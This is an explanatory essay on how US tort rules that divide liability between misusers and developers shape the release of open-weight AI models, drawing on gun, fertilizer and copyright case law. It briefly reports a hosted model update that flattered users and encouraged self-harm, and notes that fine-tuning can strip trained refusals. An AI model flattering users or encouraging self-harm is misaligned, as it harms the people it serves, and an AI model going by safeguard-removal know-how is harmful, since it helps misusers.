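# How dividing liability between misusers and developers affects the release of open-weight AI models

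## The release decision and the rules for dividing a loss

When someone uses an AI model to harm another person, a court may have to decide who pays for the damage. It can assign the loss to the misuser (the person who deliberately used the model to do harm), to the developer (the organisation that trained the model and decided how to release it), or to both in some proportion. The proportion also affects developers' incentives. A developer that expects to pay for other people's misuse has a reason to make its models harder to misuse, and may also have a reason not to publish them. These incentives work differently for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can take back.

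### What publishing weights means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for any given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and code, so the label overstates what they publish.

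The main alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart from hosted ones. The two that bear directly on liability are that the developer cannot monitor use and cannot withdraw access. A user may run an open model on a home computer, on rented cloud servers or through a company that specialises in running models. In each case, the developer does not see the requests by default and has no account to suspend.

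Recalling an open-weight model is just as difficult. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A website that stores model files can delete them, which is a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Files can also spread without any such website. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control, according to *Dual-Use Foundation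 Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA.

Developers also usually charge nothing for the download, so they can't add the cost of expected claims to its price, as a carmaker or a company that sells access to its model can. They may still earn money by selling hosted access to the same model.

Some safeguards on open-weight models are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. Users can often remove these by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, though how durable such safeguards can be made is a separate technical question. Open-weight and hosted models differ less in their safeguards than in whether they can be recalled, because users also trick hosted models into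 harmful answers, and some hosted services offer fine-tuning that can weaken their safeguards. But the developer of a hosted model can respond when it notices the problem.

Licence terms do little to close the gap. A developer may forbid harmful uses, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of breaching a contract. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

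### The parties and the developer's options

Several other people may come between the developer and the victim. A downstream modifier alters a published model and passes it on or builds on it. A host stores the files for others to download, or runs the model for paying customers. These roles matter because the misuser does not need any particular skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run directly. A victim of such a user might have grounds to blame the developer, the modifier, the host and the user, two of whom may be anonymous. Casper and colleagues observe that long chains of modification and redistribution, often across borders, make it harder to establish who is accountable.

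A developer has more options than keeping a model closed or publishing its weights as they are. It can also publish the weights with more safeguards, which includes testing what a hostile user could turn the model into. OpenAI did some of this for its gpt-oss models and reported that versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the release decision, assumes that sophisticated actors can remove default safeguards, so in the model these safeguards stop only less capable misusers.

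A third possibility is to delay the release. The Chinese company Z.ai presented its GLM-5.3 model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting such flaws, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai missed the date it had announced and published the weights on August 28. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, describe this as a good example of staged release, in which vetted security partners tried the system first, wider access and the API followed, and the weights came last. However, the delay lasted only two weeks and ended in full publication.

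A developer can also publish a weaker model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The new model still outperformed the one it replaced. Moonshot also briefly delayed the release of the weights, offering hosted access at once and promising the weights by November 4, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

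Finally, the developer can keep the weights private and offer only access to the model. It could also choose an intermediate option, such as letting approved researchers download the weights, though each extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

A developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it cannot meaningfully return to hosted access alone. But waiting deprives other people of the benefits of open weights. Researchers and firms that cannot afford to train a large model can study and adapt an open one, and a hospital or a bank can run it without sending confidential data to anyone. Moonshot argues that open models also improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software. If liability leads a developer to withhold a model, people lose these benefits and cannot sue for the loss.

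### What a victim must prove, and who then pays

The claims at issue belong mostly to tort law, which deals with wrongful acts or omissions that injure others. In the United States it is largely state law, and courts developed most of it case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff claiming negligence must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, usually one of reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law recognises. The damage requirement may be an early obstacle for victims of a cyberattack, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses such as lost revenue. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough, which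 usually means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is negligent and owes damages, but a driver who was paying attention and could not have stopped in time owes nothing, even if the cyclist's injuries are the same.

Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. If a pressure cooker leaves the factory with a defective lid and the lid bursts, the company that sold it can owe the injured cook damages even if it inspected every unit as carefully as anyone could. The cook still has to prove the defect, the injury, and the causal link between them.

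These two standards determine whether a defendant is liable. A second set of rules determines how much each defendant pays when more than one is liable. Suppose a bar keeps serving a customer who is plainly drunk, and he then drives into a pedestrian and causes $500,000 of damage. A jury puts 80% of the fault on the driver and 20% on the bar.

Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the whole $500,000 from either of them, but only once. The bar may have to pay all of it, despite its smaller share of the fault.

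Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The bar owes $100,000 and the driver $400,000, and the pedestrian has to pursue them separately.

Contribution is a claim that lets a party who has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others who are liable. If the bar has paid the full $500,000, it can sue the driver for $400,000. A statute governs these claims in most American states, according to a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018). The details therefore vary by state.

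Contributory liability is something else, despite the similar name. It is liability for helping or encouraging another person's wrong, and it usually depends on what the helper knew or intended. A locksmith who cuts keys for a man he knows to be a burglar may answer for the burglary; one who cuts the same keys for a plausible stranger normally does not. (Contributory negligence, a third term, refers to the victim's own carelessness.)

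The choice between joint and several liability and several liability makes little difference as long as everyone can pay. In the example, the bar ends up $100,000 poorer under either rule, once it has recovered any excess from the driver. The choice does affect who has the trouble and expense of collecting from the driver.

Now suppose that the driver has no insurance and no savings. Lawyers call a person who can't pay a damages award judgment-proof. A victim also collects nothing from a wrongdoer who has money but can't be identified or reached. Under several liability, the bar still pays $100,000 and the pedestrian goes without the other $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the bar pays $500,000, and its claim for contribution from the driver is worth nothing. The conventional understanding, according to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, is that this rule moves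 the cost of one defendant's insolvency from the plaintiff to the defendant who can pay.

Misusers of open-weight models are likely to be judgment-proof more often than drunk drivers are. One person with a capable model can do far more damage than they could ever pay for. If the harm is $100 million and the misuser has $1 million, the rule about the unpaid share determines who bears most of the loss. Many misusers will also be hard to find. Tse and colleagues note that developers cannot trace misuse to its source once they have published a model's weights. A hosted service at least has account records and logs, which might lead to a culprit with some assets. Publishing the weights therefore tends to weaken a developer's own claim for contribution against the person most at fault.

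### Two decisions to predict

A rule for dividing the loss can change both how much care a developer takes and whether it releases a model at all. People often confuse these two effects. A fireworks maker that faces more claims can fit longer fuses or stop selling its largest rockets. Both responses may reduce injuries, but the second also takes a product off the market.

For an open-weight developer, the care decision concerns misuse resistance, meaning anything it does before release that makes the model less useful for causing harm. The release decision is whether to publish the weights, delay publishing them, or offer access without publishing them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists both kinds of response among those that liability might encourage, with risk assessments and precautions alongside "refraining from or reducing high-risk activity". A larger share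 of the loss need not change both decisions. It might lead one developer to filter its training data and publish as planned, and lead another to cancel publication without spending anything on filtering. A developer that thinks no victim will ever win a case might change neither decision.

Some choices affect both how much care a developer takes and what it publishes. Moonshot's weaker model was a precaution, but it also meant that a more capable model went unpublished. A court might also consider publication careless, on the ground that a reasonable developer would have kept the model on its own servers. The distinction is still good enough for forecasting, because more care and less publication have different drawbacks. More care costs the developer money and may make the model somewhat less useful. Less publication deprives people of weights they would have used, and it prevents less harm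 than it seems to if misusers can turn to a similar model from a developer that no court can reach.

Timing makes the forecast harder. Liability cannot stop a release in advance, so it works only through what the developer expects. A developer that hosts its model can start cautiously or carelessly and adjust after the first complaint. A developer that publishes weights has to take nearly all its precautions before release, so the prospect of a lawsuit has to influence it by then.

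Predicting how a given division of liability affects release starts with whether the developer can be liable at all. The older law on suppliers of dangerous products, software makers and online services is a closer guide to this than the little law on published models. If the developer can be liable, the next questions are what share of the damages it would bear, how that share would change its spending on misuse resistance, and how much protection that spending would provide once the weights are public. The effect on release can be estimated only after answering these questions, because a developer that can cheaply reduce its expected liability has less reason to withhold the model. This reasoning can be checked against the record of other industries before anyone applies it to the rules now proposed for AI.

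## When suppliers of dangerous products answer for a criminal's act

American courts rarely make a manufacturer pay for a crime that someone commits with its product. Most of the cases concern guns, and a few concern fertilizer that bombers turned into explosives. The victims usually accepted that the criminal was mainly to blame, but argued that the manufacturer should also pay because it could have foreseen the crime and made it less likely.

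### Duty and superseding cause

A manufacturer can argue that it owed the victim no duty of care, or that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that a court treats as ending an earlier party's responsibility. Suppose a builder carelessly leaves a ladder outside overnight and a burglar uses it to reach a bedroom window. A court may hold that the burglar's decision was the only legal cause of the loss, even though the burglary would not have happened without the ladder.

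Courts do not always let a third party's crime excuse a defendant's carelessness. The crime usually does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a lobby lock broken may owe damages to a tenant whom an intruder attacks, because the lock is meant to keep intruders out. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, argues more broadly that a third party's crime should count as the sole legal cause and that judges should dismiss the "deep-pocket defendants".

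Duty is often the harder obstacle for victims. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty, so a case can end before a jury considers how careful the defendant was. Duty also depends on who the victim is. New York's highest court held that a landlord whose building had broken locks owed no duty to a passerby whom an attacker dragged in from the street, although it would have owed one to a tenant.

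### Gun makers and the general public

The New York Court of Appeals relied on the passerby case when it considered gun makers' liability in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). The case shows how little a shooting victim may be able to prove. A friend shot Stephen Fox and left him permanently disabled. The police never found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought out of the trunk of a car. Fox and relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers' careless sales fed an illegal market. They wanted manufacturers to supply only established shops, train sales staff to spot people buying on behalf of others, and limit bulk purchases.

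A federal jury found that 15 of 25 handgun manufacturers had failed to use reasonable care, but it awarded damages against only three, for the injuries to Fox and his mother. Because nobody could tell who had made the gun, each of the three owed a percentage of the damages equal to its share of the national handgun market. Beretta's 6.03% came to $241,000. Together the three owed about $522,000 of a $4 million loss, so even this verdict would have left most of the loss uncompensated.

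When the federal appeals court asked whether state law supported the verdict, the New York court answered that the manufacturers had owed no duty. Foreseeing a harm was not enough to create a duty. The possible plaintiffs included every victim of gun violence, and a gun passed through a distributor, a shop and often several later owners or a thief before it reached the criminal. The proposed sales rules would have cut off many lawful sales by responsible dealers, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the rules would have prevented their injuries. The court also rejected the market-share method. New York had allowed it for a drug that many companies made to an identical formula, but the manufacturers' guns and sales practices differed.

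A person who gives a dangerous object to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it can be liable for negligent entrustment. The *Hamilton* court thought this liability might extend to a manufacturer that kept selling to distributors it had reason to know were supplying the illegal market. Federal data for 1998 traced over 57% of crime guns sold by current dealers to 1.2% of dealers, but did not show whether those dealers were careless or simply sold many guns. According to the New York Appellate Digest, a later New York appeals court let a victim's negligence claim proceed in *Williams v. Beemiller*, and distinguished *Hamilton* because the plaintiffs there had not connected particular manufacturers to the criminals.

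The California Supreme Court faced a claim closer to the dispute over publishing model weights. In 1993 a gunman killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building. Two of his three weapons were TEC-DC9 assault pistols, which he had bought new through licensed dealers in Nevada. The victims argued that the manufacturer, Navegar, should never have offered such a weapon to the general public, not that it should have designed the pistol differently.

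Justice Chin's majority opinion in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001) treated this as a design claim under another name, because a jury would have to weigh the risks of the pistol's features against their benefits to decide whether releasing it to the public was careless. A 1983 California statute barred that comparison in product liability suits over guns. It still allowed claims that a manufacturer had chosen the wrong design when a better one was available, but the plaintiffs had disclaimed any such argument. They also could not rely on Navegar's advertising, because no evidence showed that it had influenced the gunman.

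Justice Werdegar dissented, arguing that the plaintiffs objected to a marketing choice, since Navegar could have made the same pistol and sold it only to the police and the military. Similarly, a victim who says that an AI developer should have kept its model on its own servers is objecting to who received the product, and a court could find the release careless even if it accepted that the model was well designed. California no longer has the rule that defeated the *Merrill* plaintiffs. Under the current *Civil Code section 1714*, the design, distribution and marketing of firearms are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care.

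### The federal statute of 2005

Congress intervened four years after *Merrill*. Cities had begun suing the gun industry in the late 1990s to recover the cost of policing and hospital care, and plaintiffs eventually represented 30 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Chicago sued over sales practices, while New Orleans argued that manufacturers should have used technology that lets only a gun's registered owner fire it, which is a claim about misuse resistance.

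Supporters of immunity said that one successful suit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. The *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005) barred most suits over criminal misuse of guns from federal and state courts, and required judges to dismiss pending ones. Earlier versions would have let victims sue over recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress dropped that provision. Many states have passed similar immunity laws, according to the campaign group Giffords.

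The Act has six exceptions. Three of them matter little here: suits against a seller convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a crime, suits for breach of contract or warranty, and enforcement actions by the Attorney General. A fourth lets victims sue a seller for negligent entrustment or for negligence based on breaking a safety statute. Another, called the predicate exception, lets them sue a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law applicable to selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm. The last exception covers defects in design or manufacture.

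Under the exception for defects, if the gun fired because of a volitional act that was a crime, that act "shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the harm, according to *VII. Product Defect Exception*, part of Everytown Law's guide for victims' lawyers. Congress thus wrote the doctrine of superseding cause into the statute and removed the judge's discretion over it. Suppose a crime causes $100 million of harm, the misuser has $1 million, and a jury would have put 70% of the fault on the misuser and 30% on the manufacturer for leaving out a cheap safety device. The clause reduces the manufacturer's $30 million share to nothing, so the victims collect at most $1 million. The manufacturer may still fit the device to please customers or regulators, but doing so does not reduce its liability for crimes.

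The Act can bar a lawsuit even when the shooting was accidental. In Pennsylvania, a 14-year-old accidentally shot his 13-year-old friend J.R. Gustafson, whose parents sued the gun's manufacturer and the shop that sold it. The trial court dismissed the suit, and the state's supreme court also sided with the companies in *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc.* (2025), in an opinion by Justice Mundy. The parents then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the Act violates the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. They objected that Congress had blocked claims based on judge-made law while allowing claims based on state statutes. The Department of Justice (2025) filed a brief opposing them.

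### Ways around the immunity

The difference between judge-made law and statutes has shaped most later litigation. In 2012 Adam Lanza killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle his mother had bought two years earlier. Families of nine of the dead sued the manufacturer, the distributor and the shop. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the theory that selling a legal semiautomatic rifle to civilians made the companies responsible for crimes committed with it. But the families also alleged that the companies had advertised the rifle for military-style attacks on perceived enemies, and the court held that this could violate the state's unfair trade practices statute and that the statute satisfied the predicate exception.

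The court also held in *Soto v. Bushmaster* that victims could sue over advertising addressed to other people. It did not decide whether the advertising had affected Lanza, and acknowledged that proving this might be a "Herculean task". No jury considered the question, because the families settled in February 2022 for $73 million. Remington, the rifle's manufacturer, had gone bankrupt, so its insurers paid. The settlement shows that a claim can be costly to a manufacturer once it survives the first attempt to dismiss it, though it is weak evidence of who would have won.

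Mexico tried a different route in 2021, when it sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they knowingly helped some dealers supply drug cartels illegally. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that a supplier does not become an accomplice by knowing that some buyers will misuse its product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces her opinion at length. The manufacturers sold to distributors on equal terms, and Mexico had not identified the corrupt dealers. Failing to police independent retailers was an omission, and omissions rarely count as aiding a crime. The same was true of failing to develop serial numbers that criminals could not remove, since federal law did not require them.

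Mexico had to prove that the companies aided a crime only because the 2005 Act ruled out an ordinary negligence claim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The justices did not consider whether the companies had been negligent. They also left open whether the companies' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. AI developers have no equivalent federal immunity, so the failure of Mexico's claim does not show that a negligence claim against a developer would fail. The decision's reasoning about accomplices matters more for technology companies, because the same test has decided several cases involving them.

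Some states have passed statutes designed to fit the Act's predicate exception. New York requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products from unlawful buyers, a duty the state's highest court had declined to create in *Hamilton*. The industry's trade association sued to block the law, but in 2025 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James* that the 2005 Act did not invalidate New York's law on its face, according to Everytown Law's *IV. Predicate Exception*. The court accepted three kinds of statute as predicates: those that expressly regulate firearms, those that courts have already applied to gun sales, and those that clearly concern such sales without mentioning guns. The same year, a New York appeals court accepted the state's general rules against deceptive practices and false advertising as predicates,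 and an Illinois trial court accepted that state's consumer protection statutes.

Courts have not accepted every statute as grounds for a suit. California's civil code includes the state's general negligence rule, so victims of another shooting argued that negligence was a statutory violation. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009). It held that Congress had meant to block ordinary negligence claims, even where a state had written its negligence rule into a statute.

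Gun makers say the new state laws revive those claims. In March 2026 NRA-ILA's *Gunmakers Petition High Court to Halt Illegitimate Attacks on Firearms Industry* (2026) described the laws as an attempt to allow suits that Congress had prohibited, and reported that manufacturers had asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The State of Montana (2026) and 23 other states supported the petition in the New York case. *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity*, by the law professors Levin and Lytton, argues instead that Congress displaced judge-made law but left state legislatures free to create new grounds for suing. The dispute is partly about who should write the rules. A state legislature can specify the controls a manufacturer must use, whereas a jury applying a general duty of care decides after the harm whether the manufacturer took enough care.

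### Fertilizer that could have been harder to detonate

The closest precedent for a duty to design products that resist misuse comes from lawsuits over two bombings that used ammonium nitrate, a common farm fertilizer that can also be used in explosives. Victims argued that manufacturers could have sold farmers a product that was harder to detonate.

Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, sued the companies they believed had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit. It held that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause that the companies could not have foreseen, partly because few people had the skill to build such a bomb. The court also rejected the claim of defective design. Under Oklahoma law, the product had to be more dangerous than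 its ordinary buyer would expect, and nothing suggested that the fertilizer was less safe than farmers, its ordinary buyers, expected.

The owner of the World Trade Center brought a similar claim over the 1993 bombing there, arguing that fertilizer makers had known for years about additives that would have made their products less explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the Third Circuit applied New York and New Jersey law and upheld the dismissal of this suit too. It held that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against a use so far from the products' purpose. It also concluded that the products were not defective when they left the factory, that the bombers had altered them, and that the bombers' acts broke the chain of causation.

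The plaintiffs had a serious argument, because only the manufacturer could change the product for every buyer at once, and a farmer would have no reason to pay extra for fertilizer that was useless to bombers. But every farmer would have paid to prevent a very rare crime, and a determined bomber might have found another material. Neither case went to trial, so no jury weighed the cost of the additive against the harm it might have prevented.

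A court today could reach a different result. After two notorious bombings, it is harder to call the crime unforeseeable, and the test for a defect varies by state. California lets juries consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, as Chin explains in *Merrill*. Under that test, whether an additive existed would be central to the case. The plaintiffs would still have to overcome the argument that the bombers alone caused the harm.

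### Files for making guns

Under California legislation passed in 2023, a person who distributes digital files for making guns, such as instructions for a 3D printer, to people who are not licensed gun makers can be liable for injuries inflicted with the resulting guns. The victim does not have to show that the distributor sold anything or helped plan the crime. Liability follows from distributing the file, which the distributor cannot then recall.

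This rule on gun-printing files is the nearest existing parallel to holding a developer liable for publishing weights, but the legislature had an easier problem. A file for printing a gun has a narrow function, so the state could restrict who may receive it without interfering with much else. A rule covering every AI model that could help a criminal would affect software that people mostly use for ordinary work. Distributors of gun files have also argued that the First Amendment protects the files as speech, and developers could argue the same about weights. Even where the rule applies, a victim has to find the distributor and connect the gun to a particular file, and both may be difficult when copies circulate anonymously.

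### How far the analogy holds for model weights

In its lawful uses, a general-purpose model is more like fertilizer than a gun or a gun file. Most people who download it want to write software or analyse documents, and it is not designed to harm anyone. The *Hamilton* court's concern about cutting off responsible buyers therefore applies strongly to a claim that a developer should have withheld its weights. It applies less to a claim that the developer should have released them with better safeguards, as long as the model stays useful. A victim would do better to identify a specific precaution, such as Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from its training data, and show that the developer could have taken it at a reasonable cost.

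Gun makers keep some control after a sale because they can stop supplying a distributor. A developer has no such control over weights that people have already downloaded, and a court that focuses on the period after release might conclude that the developer could do nothing to prevent the harm. But the developer had more control than a gun maker before release, because it could have kept the weights, offered the model through an API and refused particular requests, whereas a gun maker has to hand over the gun to sell it. If a court treats publication as the careless act, the later loss of control counts against the developer. Justice Werdegar made a similar argument in *Merrill*, and the majority rejected it only because of a statute about guns.

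Negligent entrustment depends on what a supplier knows about a particular buyer. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download usually has no such knowledge, whereas one that hosts its model may have logs or complaints about a specific account. Under this theory a developer is safer if it knows less, which could make publishing weights look more attractive than hosting. The advantage disappears if the developer gives the weights directly to a group it knows is planning attacks, or promotes the model for crime, as the Sandy Hook families said Remington had promoted its rifle.

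Unlike the gun manufacturers in Hay and Spier's economic model, a developer that gives its weights away cannot pass on expected damages through its price. A victim may also be unable to tell which of several models a criminal used. The *Hamilton* jury could divide the loss among manufacturers by market share, though the higher court later rejected that method. Downloads are a poor substitute for sales in such a calculation because one download can produce thousands of copies, and models differ in their safeguards at least as much as guns do.

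A misuser can also alter a model, as the World Trade Center bombers altered fertilizer, and the developer could argue that the dangerous version was no longer its product. That argument is weaker if removing safeguards is easy and common, because the developer should then have expected it. But easy removal also makes the victim's case harder. The victim must prove that a better safeguard would have prevented the harm, and one that an ordinary user could remove in an afternoon would have made little difference. The Oklahoma City decision's reasoning about skill may be the least applicable to AI models. The court thought such a bombing unforeseeable partly because it took rare skill, and a capable model may supply the skill a misuser lacks.

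## When software makers and online services answer for their users

Copyright owners, victims of terrorism and defrauded investors have tried to make technology companies pay for what users did. They mostly relied on contributory liability, so courts had to decide what a company must have known or intended to be liable for someone else's wrong. Under a knowledge test, a company is liable if it knew that a user was breaking the law and kept helping, while an intent test makes it liable only if it meant its product to be used for breaking the law. The Supreme Court has moved towards the intent test, which makes these claims much harder to win.

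### Video recorders and file-sharing software

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax home video recorder. They argued that customers infringed copyright by recording television programmes and that Sony had supplied the means. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It borrowed a rule from patent law that a seller is not liable for its buyers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch it later was one such use. The children's television host Mr. Rogers testified in favour of letting families record his show (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Because the rule depends on what a product can do, it can protect a product that many people misuse.

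Lower courts also used a knowledge test. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that a party is liable if it knows about an infringement and materially contributes to it. The Ninth Circuit applied this test in 2001 to Napster, whose users swapped music files found through its central index. The court held that Napster was probably liable because it could search the index for infringing files and block the users who offered them. Napster could not comply with the resulting injunction, so it shut down.

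Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed file-sharing software that needed no central index. Once people had the software, the companies could not control its use, much as a developer cannot control published weights. The Ninth Circuit held that the *Sony* rule protected them, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005). Justice Souter wrote that a company is liable for inducement if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object by its words or other active steps.

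Three kinds of evidence persuaded the Court: the companies had tried to attract former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as more people used the software. The lack of filters would not have been enough by itself. The Court did not treat giving up control as wrongful, but doing so did not protect the companies once there was other evidence of their intent.

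### Social media and terrorism

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is closer to AI misuse because it concerned a killing. After a member of ISIS killed a man at a nightclub in Turkey, the man's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. A federal statute lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids it by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money.

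The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that the companies had aided and abetted ISIS. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It was not enough that ISIS used the platforms and that the companies did little to stop it. The statute refers to knowledge, but the Court required something close to participation. The Court later applied the same reasoning to gun manufacturers when it rejected Mexico's suit.

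### Cox and the end of the knowledge test in copyright

Sony was a plaintiff in *Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 25, 2026. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices saying that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. According to Ochoa, it closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* reports that Cox said its responses to the notices had ended 98% of the infringement they identified.

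A jury awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory liability but reversed the finding of vicarious liability, which applies to a defendant that could have supervised the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. Cox had not profited directly because it charged subscribers the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

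The Supreme Court then rejected the contributory claim too. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show that intent only by proving inducement, as in *Grokster*, or by proving that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider's knowledge that particular accounts belong to infringers is not enough. Cox had not promoted piracy and had discouraged it with warnings, and internet access has many lawful uses.

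The record companies also pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives providers a safe harbor if they have a reasonable policy for removing repeat infringers. They argued that Congress would not have offered this protection unless providers could otherwise be liable. Thomas answered that the statute creates defenses and no new liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

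Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to allowing only two ways to prove intent. She would also have allowed liability for ordinary aiding and abetting, where a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge that harm is substantially certain. Cox did not know enough to be liable even under that standard, because each notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She warned that under the majority's rule internet providers realistically faced no liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity", and so had little reason to keep removing infringers.

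*Getting Online Copyright Right*, a law review article, defends the decision by arguing that earlier theories of providers' liability had no coherent basis. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach. He objects that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service: Sony had no further dealings with people who bought a Betamax, while Cox could cut off a subscriber at any time. Published weights are like the Betamax in this respect, and a hosted model is like Cox's service. *Sony* already offered a strong defense to developers that published weights. *Cox* gives hosted services similar protection, which for this kind of claim reduces any legal advantage of publishing weights instead of hosting the model.

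### How far Cox reaches

*Cox* soon affected suits against AI companies. Music publishers dropped their contributory claim against Anthropic, and the New York Times later dropped its own against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it generally harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for users' infringement. Goldstein notes in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony* that courts have not yet directly addressed whether AI companies are liable for what users generate.

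Some claims have survived. Authors allege that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that its toolkit for building AI models had many lawful uses, but in May 2026 a federal judge considered only the scripts and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. Another judge let a photographer sue Twitter, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored over 100 notices about specific images. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) notes that both judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, the Twitter ruling is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, and eBay later defeated a claim that it had knowingly left infringing listings up.

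Advertising is a firmer basis for a claim. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, promoted its video generator with images of the studios' superheroes and called it a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that a federal court found this could amount to inducement.

*Cox* is a copyright ruling, so it does not bind courts hearing claims over physical injury or cyberattacks, and state courts can keep a broader liability rule in injury cases. Justice Thomas relied on the Copyright Act's silence about liability for other people's infringement and on the close relationship between copyright and patent law. Even the ruling's effect on trademark law is uncertain, because the Supreme Court's trademark test resembles the knowledge test that *Cox* rejected.

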